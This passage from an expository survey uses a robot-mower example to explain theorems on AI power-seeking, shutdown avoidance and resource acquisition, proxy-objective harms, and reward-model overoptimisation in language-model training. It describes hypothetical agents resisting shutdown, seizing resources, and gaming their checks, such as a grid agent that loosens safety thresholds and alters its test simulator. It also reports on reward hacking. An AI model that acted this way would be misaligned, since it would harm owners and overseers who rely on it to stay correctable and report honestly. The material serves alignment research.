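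They illustrate this with a universe made of bits. Burning a bit destroys it and releases one unit of energy, which is enough to turn a 0 into a 1. The agent scores a point for each 1 in the regions it cares about. Suppose its home region reads 0000 and the region next door, which it doesn't care about, reads 0110. If the agent uses only its home region, it can burn two bits to flip the other two and score 2. If it burns all four bits next door instead, it can flip every bit at home and score 4.

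Now suppose the agent values each 1 next door at 0.4. If it spares the two 1s there and burns only the zeros, it can still get three 1s at home, for a total of 3.8. Burning everything next door still scores 4, so the agent does that, even though it places some value on the 1s it destroys. If it values them at 0.6 each, sparing them scores 4.2, so it burns only the zeros.

The physicist Frank Tipler argued that resources are so plentiful that powerful machines would not need ours. Benson-Tilsen and Soares answered that plentiful resources elsewhere would not be enough to protect the Earth. Anyone who expects the agent to spare it has to show that stripping it would use more resources than it yielded, and they estimate that sunlight alone provides about ten million joules per square metre of land per day. In the garden example, a golf course down the road has far more grass than the neighbour's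 lawn, but that protects the lawn only if the mower cannot cut both.

A real mower often can't do both, at least not today. The model leaves this out, because its agent acts in every region at every step. The agent's score also depends only on the final state, so delay never lowers it, whereas the two hours lost in fetching a second mower mattered a great deal. And each region changes according to fixed rules that the agent knows, so the model can include a neighbour who objects only if the objection is predictable. The theorems are sound, but they describe an agent that faces none of these constraints. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge some of the model's limits, noting that their agent is more or less omniscient and stands outside the world it acts on.

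### Counting goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) asked in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* what the best policy looks like for most goals an agent might have. They used a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and a reward function gives each state a number. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

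They defined power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. For a state s, it is roughly the average, over many possible reward functions R, of how well an agent starting there could do:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the total discounted reward of the best policy from s onwards. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for being in s, which the agent cannot control, and the fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

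Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A mower that is permanently off has one state to stay in, so its power is 1/2, the average of a single draw. A mower that can settle on either of two lawns gets the better of two draws, which averages 2/3. With three lawns, the average is 3/4.

More lawns also make it less likely that "off" is the best place to end up. If a mower can finish on the front lawn, on the back lawn or switched off, there are six ways to assign rewards of 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes. "Off" gets the 10 in two of them, and a lawn gets it in the other four. With ten lawns and eleven different rewards, "off" would get the highest reward in only one of every eleven assignments. Turner and colleagues proved a general version of this. When an agent maximises its long-run average reward, can't leave the shutdown state and has other states it could settle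 in, at least as many ways of assigning the rewards favour avoiding shutdown as favour accepting it. In *Pac-Man*, most reward functions favour avoiding a ghost that would end the game, although few of them resemble the game's own scoring.

The theorem covers shutdown and keeping options open, but Turner and colleagues only conjectured about gathering resources at other agents' expense. They wrote that they did not yet formally understand when seeking power, in their sense, takes it from others.

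Even within the model, gaining more power is not always optimal. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a counterexample in which one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, yet the first is optimal for only a third of goals and the second for two thirds. The same numbers could describe a garden where a mower can go either to a depot from which it can reach three lawns, or down a lane that leads straight to two of them. The depot keeps more options open, but if the best lawn is equally likely to be any of the three, the lane is the more direct route to it two times out of three.

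Real agents are seldom optimal, so *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption that they are. It covers any procedure whose choices depend on an adjustable setting, such as a reward function. The procedure is retargetable if rearranging the setting can change which outcome it chooses. Suppose each setting that leads the mower to "off" can be rearranged into n different settings that lead it to a lawn, and no two "off" settings produce the same lawn setting. Then at least n times as many settings lead to a lawn as to "off".

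A mower that returns to its dock and shuts down regardless of its settings isn't retargetable, so the result doesn't apply to it. Turner and Tadepalli take their example of a more capable system from *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game of traps and treasure. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, explored too poorly to leave the first room, so rearranging the rewards for treasure could never make it leave. An algorithm that explores well enough to find a sword three rooms away can learn to leave when the sword becomes worth more than the key in the first room. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will generally be more retargetable, and so more likely to produce agents that seek power.

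However, the result also covers a procedure that picks its final outcome at random. A mower that chose this way would end up on a lawn two times out of three because two of its three possible outcomes are lawns, and this counts as a tendency to seek power. Such a weak tendency is little evidence about whether the mower would put any effort into staying on.

### What the counts leave unproved

Thorstad objects that the count of states depends on how the modeller divides up the possibilities. Suppose that instead of a single "off" state the agent can enter Dreamland, a large network of states which it can never leave and in which it does only harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most goals favour going there. Either most agents would go, in which case shutdown resistance has an easy fix, or a sensible agent would treat all of Dreamland's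 states as much the same. In the second case, the number of states doesn't predict what the agent will do, so the fact that "off" is a single state doesn't predict that the agent will avoid it.

Thorstad also doubts that we can learn much about an agent's actual goals by rearranging them. Someone who values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100 would rob her if the two numbers were swapped. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates many more rearrangements in which a crime ranks highest, but it doesn't make this person any more likely to commit a crime. Their values did not come out of their upbringing at random, and an AI system's may not come out of training at random either. Turner and colleagues partly anticipated this objection. They wrote that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage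 the wrong kind of power-seeking.

Gallow grants the assumption that desires are drawn at random, but still reaches a much weaker conclusion than Bostrom's. In a one-off choice between two acts, an agent with random desires is equally likely to prefer either. With more acts, or a series of choices, the agent is biased towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards choices that allow more choices later. These biases can be weak. In Gallow's example of the first, the agent's chances of preferring each of three acts are about 38%, 33% and 29%.

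The third bias comes closest to resource-gathering. Suppose an agent is offered a different prize each day for five days and can take only one. If its preferences are random, the first prize is its favourite only one time in five, so it will probably wait. But Gallow shows that this is not a general bias towards survival. Imagine an agent that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. More possible plans start with roulette than with the safe option, so a randomly chosen goal is more likely to favour roulette.

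These results assume that an agent may care about anything, including how it gets what it wants. An agent that loves calculating digits of pi might dislike interrupting its work to seize more computers. Gallow points out that earlier formal work mostly ruled out such preferences. That is a serious problem for anyone hoping to predict a powerful agent's behaviour while knowing nothing about its goals.

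This is much less of a problem for the mower. The theorems count goals because they deal with agents whose goals nobody knows, but we know that this mower's goal is square metres of cut grass. Its second machine was worth 600 extra square metres and its off switch 50, and neither figure depends on how many other goals there might have been or how anyone numbered the parking bays. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* raises a further doubt, that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal and that the existing accounts don't support its frightening conclusions. This is also much less of a problem for the mower, because a step promotes the goal of a maximiser with a numerical score if it raises the expected score. The critics have mostly weakened the claim that almost any capable agent would behave this way, and the argument still largely holds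 for an agent with a known, open-ended score.

### When power is hard to rank

Even if nearly every agent would like more power, it is often unclear which of two options gives more. Tarsney proved that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict the choices of agents with unknown goals.

Suppose there are four possible outcomes and an agent can have one of two abilities. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise any one outcome's probability to a half, leaving the others at a sixth each. An agent that is happy with everything except one disaster does better with the first ability, which guarantees a good result, because the second leaves a one-in-six chance of the disaster. An agent that wants one outcome and regards the rest as worthless does better with the second, which gives it a half chance of success instead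 of a third. We therefore can't predict which ability an agent will choose without knowing which of these goals it has.

The exception, Tarsney argues, is an agent with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Such power is more useful than almost any other position for almost any goal, so the agent may give up a lot and take large risks to get it. In a world like the present one, even the most powerful cannot hope for anything like this, and chasing power is risky and means giving up other things worth having. Tarsney thinks we may learn relatively little from the tendency in such a world.

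### From some more to everything

Thorstad denies that an agent must seek power just because power would help it, and adds that seeking some power is far from seeking enough to disempower humanity permanently. A mower with ten hours of work ahead has reason to fetch another mower, but the calculation so far gives it no reason to seize every mower in the country. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne give the example of nation-states, which seek power without destroying all their competitors. This may be partly because states give at least modest weight to the welfare of people elsewhere.

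A mower scored only on area gives no weight to anyone's welfare, so other things have to limit what it acquires. One limit is the time each acquisition takes. The first helper may be ten minutes away in the owner's shed and the next two hours away in a shop, while the fiftieth may involve weeks of negotiation. The mower stops acquiring helpers when getting the next one would take more than half the time it has left. It could end up with everything only if acquisitions stayed quick even after the easy ones were gone.

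It would also need a long horizon. If every machine can fetch others, a ten-hour job justifies a fleet of eight. In a hundred-hour job, doubling the fleet would remain worthwhile until four hours from the end, and the 48 doublings by then would produce about 280 trillion machines. The agent would run out of mowers to acquire and grass to cut long before that. But an agent with a distant deadline, or none, keeps acquiring resources until something outside its calculation stops it.

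People can be that something. Suppose each attempt to get another mower carries some risk that the neighbours will object and shut the whole fleet down at once. The table shows the position with ten hours left, when getting each extra mower would still take two hours of one machine's time.

| Mowers already running | What one more would add (m²) | Highest risk of losing everything that is worth taking | What removing a 1% risk of losing everything is worth (m²) |
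|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 37.5% | 10 |
| 10 | 600 | 5.7% | 100 |
| 100 | 600 | 0.6% | 1,000 |

An agent with one mower will take a large risk to get a second, but an agent with a hundred should refuse nearly any risk to get one more. The prospect of resistance therefore restrains the agent most when it already has a lot. But the last column rises just as fast, because having more to lose also gives the agent more reason to protect itself, as it did for the mower with 500 Saturdays ahead of it. With a hundred mowers, removing a 1% risk is worth more than getting another machine. Resistance therefore restrains the agent only if the agent can't easily get round it.

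An agent can gain power without taking it from anyone. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that they would all accept whatever toppings any one of them suggested. Each friend has complete power over the order without reducing anyone else's. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't give way. The owner might be happy for the mower to run on Saturday afternoon but would object to it running at five o'clock on Sunday morning, and it could then mow only if the owner couldn't stop it.

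An agent might also trade for resources. Some sceptics had argued that cooperation is useful for almost any goal, so intelligent machines would have to behave well. Benson-Tilsen and Soares answered them with a model in which the agent trades only while trading brings in more than taking would. A mower that needs a second machine for the afternoon may well rent a neighbour's, because stealing it would bring the police and end the job. If nobody could stop the mower from taking the machine, and its score counted neither the neighbour's loss nor the law, it would have no reason to pay the rent.

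## What happens to everything the objective leaves out

An agent that gathers resources often has to take them from something else, as when the agent burned the bits in the region next door. Anything the objective omits is at risk if it uses water, money, space or time that could raise the score. How much people lose depends on how much they value what the agent takes.

### Ten units of water

Suppose the mower's score is the weight of its clippings, and the owner connects it to the sprinklers so that it can grow grass as well as cut it. The garden gets ten units of water a day. The grass receives g units and the flowers receive the rest, f = 10 − g. The mower's score rises with g. The owner wants both a lawn and flowers, with diminishing returns in each, so the intended utility is

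ln g + ln f

The garden starts with two units of water on the grass and eight on the flowers. The mower then moves water to the grass a little at a time.

| Water for grass | Water for flowers | Owner's utility |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

At first the mower makes the owner better off, because the lawn was dry and the flowers had plenty of water. An owner who checked the garden at this stage would have good evidence that the objective worked. Once the grass has 8 units, the gain is gone, and any further increase leaves the owner worse off than without the mower. Going from 9 units to 9.99 gives the grass 11% more water but lowers the owner's utility by 4.5, about ten times what the owner gained as the grass went from 2 units to 5. As the flowers' water approaches zero, the owner's utility falls without limit.

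### The incomplete-proxy theorem

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021; first presented at NeurIPS 2020) proves a general version of this. In its model, L attributes describe the world, and the designer's utility U rises with each one. A constraint, C(s) ≤ 0, limits which states s of the world are possible. C also rises with each attribute, so at some point getting more of one means accepting less of another. Each attribute i has a lower bound, bᵢ.

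The designer gives the robot a proxy utility function that depends on only J of the L attributes. The robot then changes the world gradually, by any route, and the proxy either rises as high as it can go or keeps rising for ever.

Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute the proxy omits is at its lower bound. The proof is short. Suppose the flowers still had some water at the end. The robot could take a little away, which would loosen the constraint and let it raise an attribute the proxy includes. That would increase the proxy, so the robot could not have finished. The theorem adds to Russell's informal remark about variables going to extreme values by showing that, for things people want more of, the extreme is the bad one.

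The second theorem concerns how bad the result can be. Pick any level of utility u, however low. Optimising the proxy will eventually bring the designer's utility down to u or below if two conditions hold:

1. The set of states that are both possible and worth at least u is compact, whichever u we pick. Loosely, this means that nobody can keep changing the world in one direction without reaching a state that is either impossible or worse than u.
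2. At least one unmentioned attribute has a low enough lower bound.

Conversely, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also proved that if the first condition does not hold, a robot could optimise at least one incomplete proxy for ever without the damage growing in this way.

To show what sort of preferences lead to trouble, they define the sensitivity of an attribute as

(∂U / ∂sᵢ) ÷ (∂C / ∂sᵢ)

This is roughly how much utility the designer gains by spending one more unit of resources on attribute i. The first condition holds if every attribute's sensitivity falls towards zero as the attribute grows, provided that U and C are sums of separate terms and the marginal cost of each attribute stays above some fixed positive amount. In the garden, the sensitivities are 1/g and 1/f. The flowers can't get less than zero water, but because utility is logarithmic, it falls without limit as their water approaches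 zero, so the lower bound is low enough for the theorem.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content to users. The designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. An even split would give 5 of each, a total of 20. If the system pursues only revenue and engagement quality, and the other two can't fall below zero, it ends with about 7.1 of each and zero of the other two, a total of 14.1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell tried every pair of attributes as the proxy, and optimising each pair eventually left the designer worse off than at the start.

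### Where the theorem is too weak and too strong

In the published NeurIPS reviews of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), one reviewer complained that the results depend heavily on the assumptions. The reviewer described the second theorem as nearly a tautology, since it says that moving arbitrarily far must do unlimited damage unless there is a way to move arbitrarily far without doing that damage. Another reviewer rejected the whole setup because it presupposes an AI that can perform any task. The first complaint is fair, but the second seems less so, because the mower in the garden can do the damage using only a sprinkler valve.

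The philosopher Sven Neth makes two more precise criticisms in *Against Proxy Optimization*. First, the theorem guarantees harm only if the lower bound on some neglected good is low enough, and in practice it might not be. In one of Neth's examples, happiness and beauty compete for resources, and true utility is their sum. An optimiser that pursues only happiness ends with about 4.25 units of it and no beauty. If the world started with three units of each, the total falls from 6 to 4.25. But if it started with two of each and some resources unused, the total rises from 4 to 4.25, because beauty cannot go below zero and so the loss of two units is smaller than the gain in happiness.

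Neth's second criticism is that compactness rules out any utility function with a limit to how bad things can get. People can surely suffer from a bad proxy even if their losses are finite. Neth therefore proposes a different condition, Actual Balance, which requires that some attribute the proxy omits is above its minimum today, and that every possible world with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today's world. Together with the first theorem, this implies that maximising the proxy leads to a world worse than today's.

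The garden meets this condition even if dead flowers are only a limited loss. Suppose the owner's utility is ln(1 + g) + ln(1 + f). It starts at 3.30, and the best possible garden without flowers gives 2.40, so the owner still loses even though nothing falls without limit. This condition is a better basis for the argument than the original theorem, because people can judge whether "we would rather have today's world than any world without this" is true of the things they value. Like the original theorem, it describes only where the optimisation ends up. How soon the harm begins depends on how hard the agent pursues its score and by what route.

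### Adding the flowers to the score

Adding the missing term for flowers to the score does not necessarily protect them. Suppose the owner changes the score to g + 0.9f, so that flowers count almost as much as grass. Moving one unit of water from the flowers to the grass adds 1 to the score and subtracts 0.9. The net gain is 0.1 whether the flowers have eight units left or only one, so the mower moves all the water. A weight of 0.99 would have the same result, and a weight of 1.1 would kill the lawn instead.

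| Score the mower maximises | Grass | Flowers | Owner's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| g | 10 | 0 | unlimited loss |
| ln g | 10 | 0 | unlimited loss |
| g + 0.9f | 10 | 0 | unlimited loss |
| ln g + 0.1 ln f | 9.09 | 0.91 | 2.11 |
| ln g + 0.5 ln f | 6.67 | 3.33 | 3.10 |
| ln g + ln f | 5 | 5 | 3.22 |

With ln g + 0.5 ln f, the weight on flowers is only half what it should be, yet the owner gets 3.10 out of a possible 3.22. This is because the marginal value of water on the flowers, 0.5/f, rises as they dry out. When they are down to one unit, another unit adds about 0.5 to the score at the flower bed and 0.11 on the lawn, so the mower sends water back. In this garden, any weight from a quarter to four leaves the owner at least as well off as at the start. At a weight of 0.1 the owner does worse than that, but the flowers survive. If the objective omits the flowers, their weight is zero,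 and the mower sends no water back however dry they get. Diminishing returns on the grass alone don't help (second row), because the score still includes nothing that competes with grass.

Stuart Armstrong's *When Goodharting is optimal* (2019) reached a similar conclusion about an agent that is unsure which goal is right. In his example, a robot is 50.1% sure that it should earn a point for each turn on a left-hand square, and 49.9% sure that the points are on the right. Its best policy is to go left and stay there forever. Armstrong argues that this is not a mistake if the two goals really are linear. Going back and forth would waste turns on the square in between, and someone who wanted the robot on the right would have agreed to the policy before knowing which side had the higher probability.

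Staying on one square looks like a mistake because human values are not linear. We don't think a universe with twice as much friendship and no fun is as good as one with both. When Armstrong made each further turn on a square count slightly less, and also discounted later turns, the robot kept returning to both squares for ever, however unequal the probabilities. But this works only if the right goal is among those the robot is considering. Armstrong thought ensuring this was probably the most important problem in the area.

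A linear weight can also stop making sense when circumstances change. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019) gives the example of someone who values both the total well-being of a population and its average. A weighting that looks sensible at today's population size could make the average almost irrelevant if new technology allowed a much larger population.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from training language models, gives some evidence of this problem from real training. It describes a search agent whose reward was a weighted sum of terms for correctness, grounding its answers, keeping costs down and avoiding redundancy. During training, the last three improved while the share of exactly correct answers fell, and the overall training score looked healthy throughout. The agent got worse at what its designers cared about most, even though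 the reward included it, because the other terms were easier to raise.

Linear sums don't always end this badly. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) describes their limitation geometrically, using the boundary formed by the best combinations of goals an agent can achieve. Where that boundary curves inwards, no choice of weights makes a maximiser pick a point on that stretch. The garden's boundary is a straight line, so a maximiser with a linear score goes to one end unless the weights are exactly equal. If the boundary bulges outwards, a linear score can work well. Suppose plants grow with the square root of the water they receive, and the score is total growth, with flowers weighted at 0.9. The mower then gives 5.5 units to the grass and 4.5 to the flowers, which the owner values at 3.21, almost the maximum. The diminishing returns here come from the plants rather than the score, but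 the effect is the same.

An agent may also care a little about what its designers want, beyond the score they gave it. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, model an agent that has limited effort to divide between several kinds of quality, only some of which anyone evaluates. A number λ between 0 and 1 represents how far the evaluation drives its behaviour. If w is the true importance of a quality and r is its weight in the evaluation, the agent gives it a weight of

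- λr + (1 − λ)w if the evaluation covers it
- (1 − λ)w if it doesn't.

With r and w both equal to 1 and λ at 0.5, these weights are 1 and 0.5. The garden's score is then ln g + 0.5 ln f, which includes the flowers even though nobody evaluates them. At λ = 0.9 the flowers' weight drops to 0.1. Wang and Huang proved that, under their assumptions, an agent never puts more effort into the unevaluated qualities than the designer would want, and usually puts in less. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom had shown in 1991 that workers similarly shift effort from tasks that are hard to measure to ones that are easy to measure. This loss of effort is a much milder outcome than the theorem's, but it depends on the agent having absorbed some of the intended goal, and a mower scored only on clippings has absorbed none of it.

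### One patch at a time

Suppose the owner sees the flowers wilting and changes the score to ln g + ln f, which has the right form and weights for both. The mower now gives five units of water to the grass, five to the flowers and none to the vegetable patch, which shares the same supply. The owner can add the vegetables to the score next, and then the hedge, but will discover each omission when something starts to die.

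A group of DeepMind researchers suggested that the single goal of maximising cleanliness could lead a kitchen robot to learn everything from handling utensils to encouraging children to make less mess. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, replied that it could also lead the robot to destroy the utensils, the pets and the children, because the kitchen would then stay clean permanently. The designer can add rules against this, but someone has to check whether they still work whenever the household gains a new kind of utensil, a parakeet or a toddler, and the robot's reward gives it no reason to do the checking.

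*Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) shows that a weighted sum can fail because it leaves out the context that should activate a constraint, and that adjusting the weights won't fix this. If the owner wants the sprinklers off whenever children are on the lawn, no weighting of grass against flowers will achieve that, because the objective also has to include whether children are there.

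The list of things an objective leaves out grows as the agent gains abilities. Wang and Huang assume that some fraction of the possible pairs of an agent's tools can interact in ways that need separate evaluation. Ten tools form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950, so a team that adds a fixed number of checks for each new tool covers a shrinking share of these interactions. This assumes that one check can't cover many interactions, but a rule such as "never spend money without asking" covers many.

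Marklund and colleagues describe how patching might go wrong for an AI agent that maintains an electricity grid's software. Its objective penalises power cuts and rewards code that passes regular simulation tests. Most power cuts are protective shutdowns, triggered when sensor readings cross a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then alters the simulator so that the new code still passes. The designers could patch either loophole once they knew about it. Marklund and colleagues accept that no single failure is inevitable, but argue that there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

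They support this with a lower bound on the information a safe objective must contain. The bound is roughly the number of bits needed to identify a safe outcome, multiplied by the number of safe outcomes the objective must identify. One safe outcome is not enough, because the agent may be unable to bring it about. For a coding agent, they suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that the objective might need to identify millions or billions of them.

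The bound depends heavily on such guesses. Suppose a safe outcome scores at least 0.5, the formula's benchmark for optimising an arbitrary objective is 0.001, and the agent has at most a one-in-a-million chance of being able to produce any particular outcome. The formula then gives about four million bits, or half a megabyte, which is less than many photographs. The main theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome gives no information about any other, so knowing that an owner objects to flattened tulips wouldn't help predict whether they object to flattened daffodils. A second version allows perfect generalisation within groups of similar outcomes, but none between groups. The general point about unlisted failures is convincing, but the bound doesn't establish that a safe objective would have to be astronomically long.

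The designer can also keep changing the objective while the agent works. In the garden, "more grass" is a good instruction until the grass has five units, and then "more flowers" is. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that a sequence of incomplete proxies can keep improving things if each one covers the attributes with the highest sensitivity at the time, and if the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for the designer to keep up. But working out the sensitivities requires the true utility function, as Neth and one of the NeurIPS reviewers object, and a designer who had that would not need a proxy.

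Stopping the mower whenever the garden seems to be getting worse would be easier, and Neth considers it a plausible remedy. The owner would need only a general sense of how things are going. Even that can be hard to get, because tulips may take a week to wilt, and a heatwave could wilt them too.

Another fix is to forbid the agent from changing anything its objective doesn't mention. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this prevents the harm in their model, where only the agent changes anything. But the reviewer pointed out that in a real garden, a robot told to keep a growing tree at the same height would have to keep cutting it.

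### When leaving something out does no harm

Every objective leaves out nearly everything, and most omissions don't matter. Sometimes an omission is harmless because the measured thing is always the better use of the resource, however much of it there already is. In another of Neth's examples, two attributes share a budget of 5, and one is always worth twice as much as the other. The proxy counts only the more valuable one, so maximising the proxy also maximises true utility. Similarly, an owner who always valued a unit of water on the lawn twice as much as a unit on the flowers would want all ten units on the lawn.

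Leaving something out of the objective is also harmless if it rises along with what is measured. If the owner likes the birds that come to eat worms in damp grass, a mower that waters the lawn will attract more of them even though its objective doesn't count birds. Wang and Huang note that unevaluated qualities can "free-ride" on the effort an agent puts into evaluated ones, but that some neglect remains when the link is imperfect. The link also has to hold for the methods the agent uses. If the mower finds a fertiliser that thickens the grass but kills the worms, the birds will leave even as the clippings get heavier.

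A partial link may be enough to save the flowers if they count at all in the score. Suppose the garden has a wide sprinkler that delivers 0.7 units to the grass and 0.5 to the flowers for every unit of water it uses, figures that match one of Armstrong's examples. Under the score g + 0.9f, a unit through the sprinkler is worth 1.15, compared with 1 through a hose on the lawn. The mower uses the sprinkler, the grass gets seven units and the flowers five, and the owner's utility is 3.56, higher than under any split of the hose water. A mower scored on grass alone would still use the hose.

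Finally, the two things may not share any resource. If the flowers have their own rain barrel, the mower has no reason to touch them. They stay safe as long as the mower can't run a hose from the barrel to the lawn.

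## How the damage depends on how hard the objective is pursued

In the garden with ten units of water, the mower helped its owner while it raised the grass's share from two units to five, but left the owner worse off than at the start once that share passed eight. The misspecified objective stayed the same while the optimisation pressure increased. Optimisation pressure is how hard a system searches for a high score, or how strongly its training selects for one.

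Goodhart's law says that a measure tends to stop being a good guide once people make it a target. *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 version, that a statistical pattern usually breaks down when people start relying on it to control something. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant later separated four ways this can happen. In the regressional type, the measure contains some noise, so the top scorers are partly lucky. In the extremal type, the measure tracks the goal over the usual range but not beyond it. Heavier clippings mean a healthier lawn, for example, until the mower starts pouring on fertiliser. In the causal type, the measure goes along with the goal but doesn't produce it. Birds gather on damp, healthy grass, but a mower scored on birds could attract them by scattering seed on a dead lawn. In the adversarial type, someone games the measure, like a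 gardener paid by the weight of clippings who puts last week's back in the bag.

### Choosing the best of many

The regressional type is the easiest to calculate. Suppose the owner tests several mowing programs and keeps the one with the highest score. The programs' true values follow a normal distribution (the usual bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The test adds an independent error with the same distribution:

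measured score = true value + error

Half of the variation in scores comes from error, so on average a program's true value is half its score. The best of 10 programs scores about 2.2 and is worth about 1.1. The best of 1,000 scores about 4.6 and is worth about 2.3. The owner gets less than the score suggests in both cases, but a longer search still finds a better program.

This changes if the error has a heavy tail, meaning that huge errors are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) uses Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom as an example. Most errors are about as small as before, but roughly one in a thousand is above 10. The table gives the average true value of the top-scoring program under each kind of error.

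| Programs tested | Normal error | Heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 0.73 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 0.35 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.44 | 0.03 |

With a million programs, the winner's score is typically above 100. No program is truly that good, but about one error in a million is that large, so nearly all of the score is error. The expected true value falls from about 0.41 for a program that scores 10 to about 0.04 for one that scores 100. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) calls this the strong form of Goodhart's law. When the error's tail is a power law thicker than the goal's, the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the top scores. If the error is normally distributed, only a very weak form of the law holds.

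Kwa and colleagues proved a general result for scores that equal true value plus an independent error. If the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than true value's, the average true value of the options scoring above a threshold falls back to the average across all options as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is light enough and true value has no upper limit, the average true value of the options above the threshold rises without limit instead.

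They call the first result "catastrophic Goodhart", which is a strong name. An owner who tests a million programs and ends up with an average one has wasted a lot of time, but the garden is no worse than if they had picked a program at random. Real harm occurs only when the things that raise the score also lower the true value, as when the grass took the flowers' water. The theorem about incomplete proxies covers that case, which independent errors can't produce.

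Light tails don't guarantee safety if the error depends on the true value. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the measure is exact for very good and very bad options, but for middling ones, with true values between −1 and 1, it adds a normal error with a standard deviation of 2. The errors average zero at every true value, so a designer who checked for bias would find none. Yet nearly all the extremely high scores belong to middling options, because a large error is more common than an equally large true value, so the gain from selecting on this measure again fades to zero.

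### Over-optimised reward models

The best-known measurements of this effect come from language models. Developers often use people's choices between pairs of answers to train a reward model, which predicts which answers people would prefer. They then train the language model to score well on these predictions, which serve as a proxy for what people want. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

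Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied how far answers can be optimised against a reward model before they get worse. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a stand-in for people and called its score the gold reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimised answers against each proxy and measured how the gold reward changed.

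They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite, exactly as the owner picked a mowing program. The second way was reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself. In both, they measured how far the resulting behaviour had moved from the original model using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the same outputs. For best-of-n it equals ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.4 for the best of 10 and 5.9 for the best of 1,000. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two curves fitted the gold reward well:

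- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the method and the proxy. Roughly, α describes how quickly the gold reward rises at first, and β how strongly the proxy's flaws reduce it. The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β) and loses all its gain at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve loses all its gain at about 2.7 times the distance of its peak. Beyond those points, the optimised answers are worse than the original model's.

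Distance grows so slowly with n that the decline in best-of-n can be spread over a very long search. If the peak came at 100 answers, the fitted curve would not return to zero until about 5 million. Gao and colleagues proposed the formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they tested it up to n = 60,000.

If the proxy had been the gold reward plus independent normal noise, the gold reward would have kept rising with the proxy score instead of falling, as it did for the owner's mowing programs. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the fall to the extremal type, meaning that the proxy had learned rules, such as "longer answers are better", that held for its training examples but failed beyond them. Kwa and colleagues offer a compatible explanation. They tested two open reward models and found scores consistent with light tails, so they suspect that the errors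 in Gao's proxies depended on true quality.

Larger proxies had smaller values of β, so they could be optimised harder before the gold score fell. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. Gao and colleagues had expected a larger language model to exploit a proxy sooner, but the gold score peaked at almost the same distance for a model with 6 billion parameters as for one with 1.2 billion. They compared only these two sizes, and warned that their curves might not hold for models capable of deliberately manipulating the proxy. The experiment also leaves out any mistakes the gold model makes about what people want.

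Later work has found the same pattern in other settings. Some training methods do without a separate reward model and train the language model directly on people's preferences. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning curve also fits these methods when GPT-4's judgements are used in place of the gold reward. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reuses a set of small grid worlds built to test safety. Further training reliably raised the score the agents could see, but their hidden safety score did not improve and sometimes fell.

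The damage also depends on which answers the proxy misranks. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) compares a proxy that reverses the ranking of the very best answers with one that reverses the ranking of the worst. When the errors are at the top, results look acceptable under light optimisation and then collapse under heavier optimisation. A proxy that ranks the best answers correctly is enough to guide training, even if it misranks bad ones. This makes sense because a strong search ends up choosing only among the top scorers. A proxy's accuracy on a typical sample of answers can therefore be a poor guide to how well it will work under heavy optimisation.

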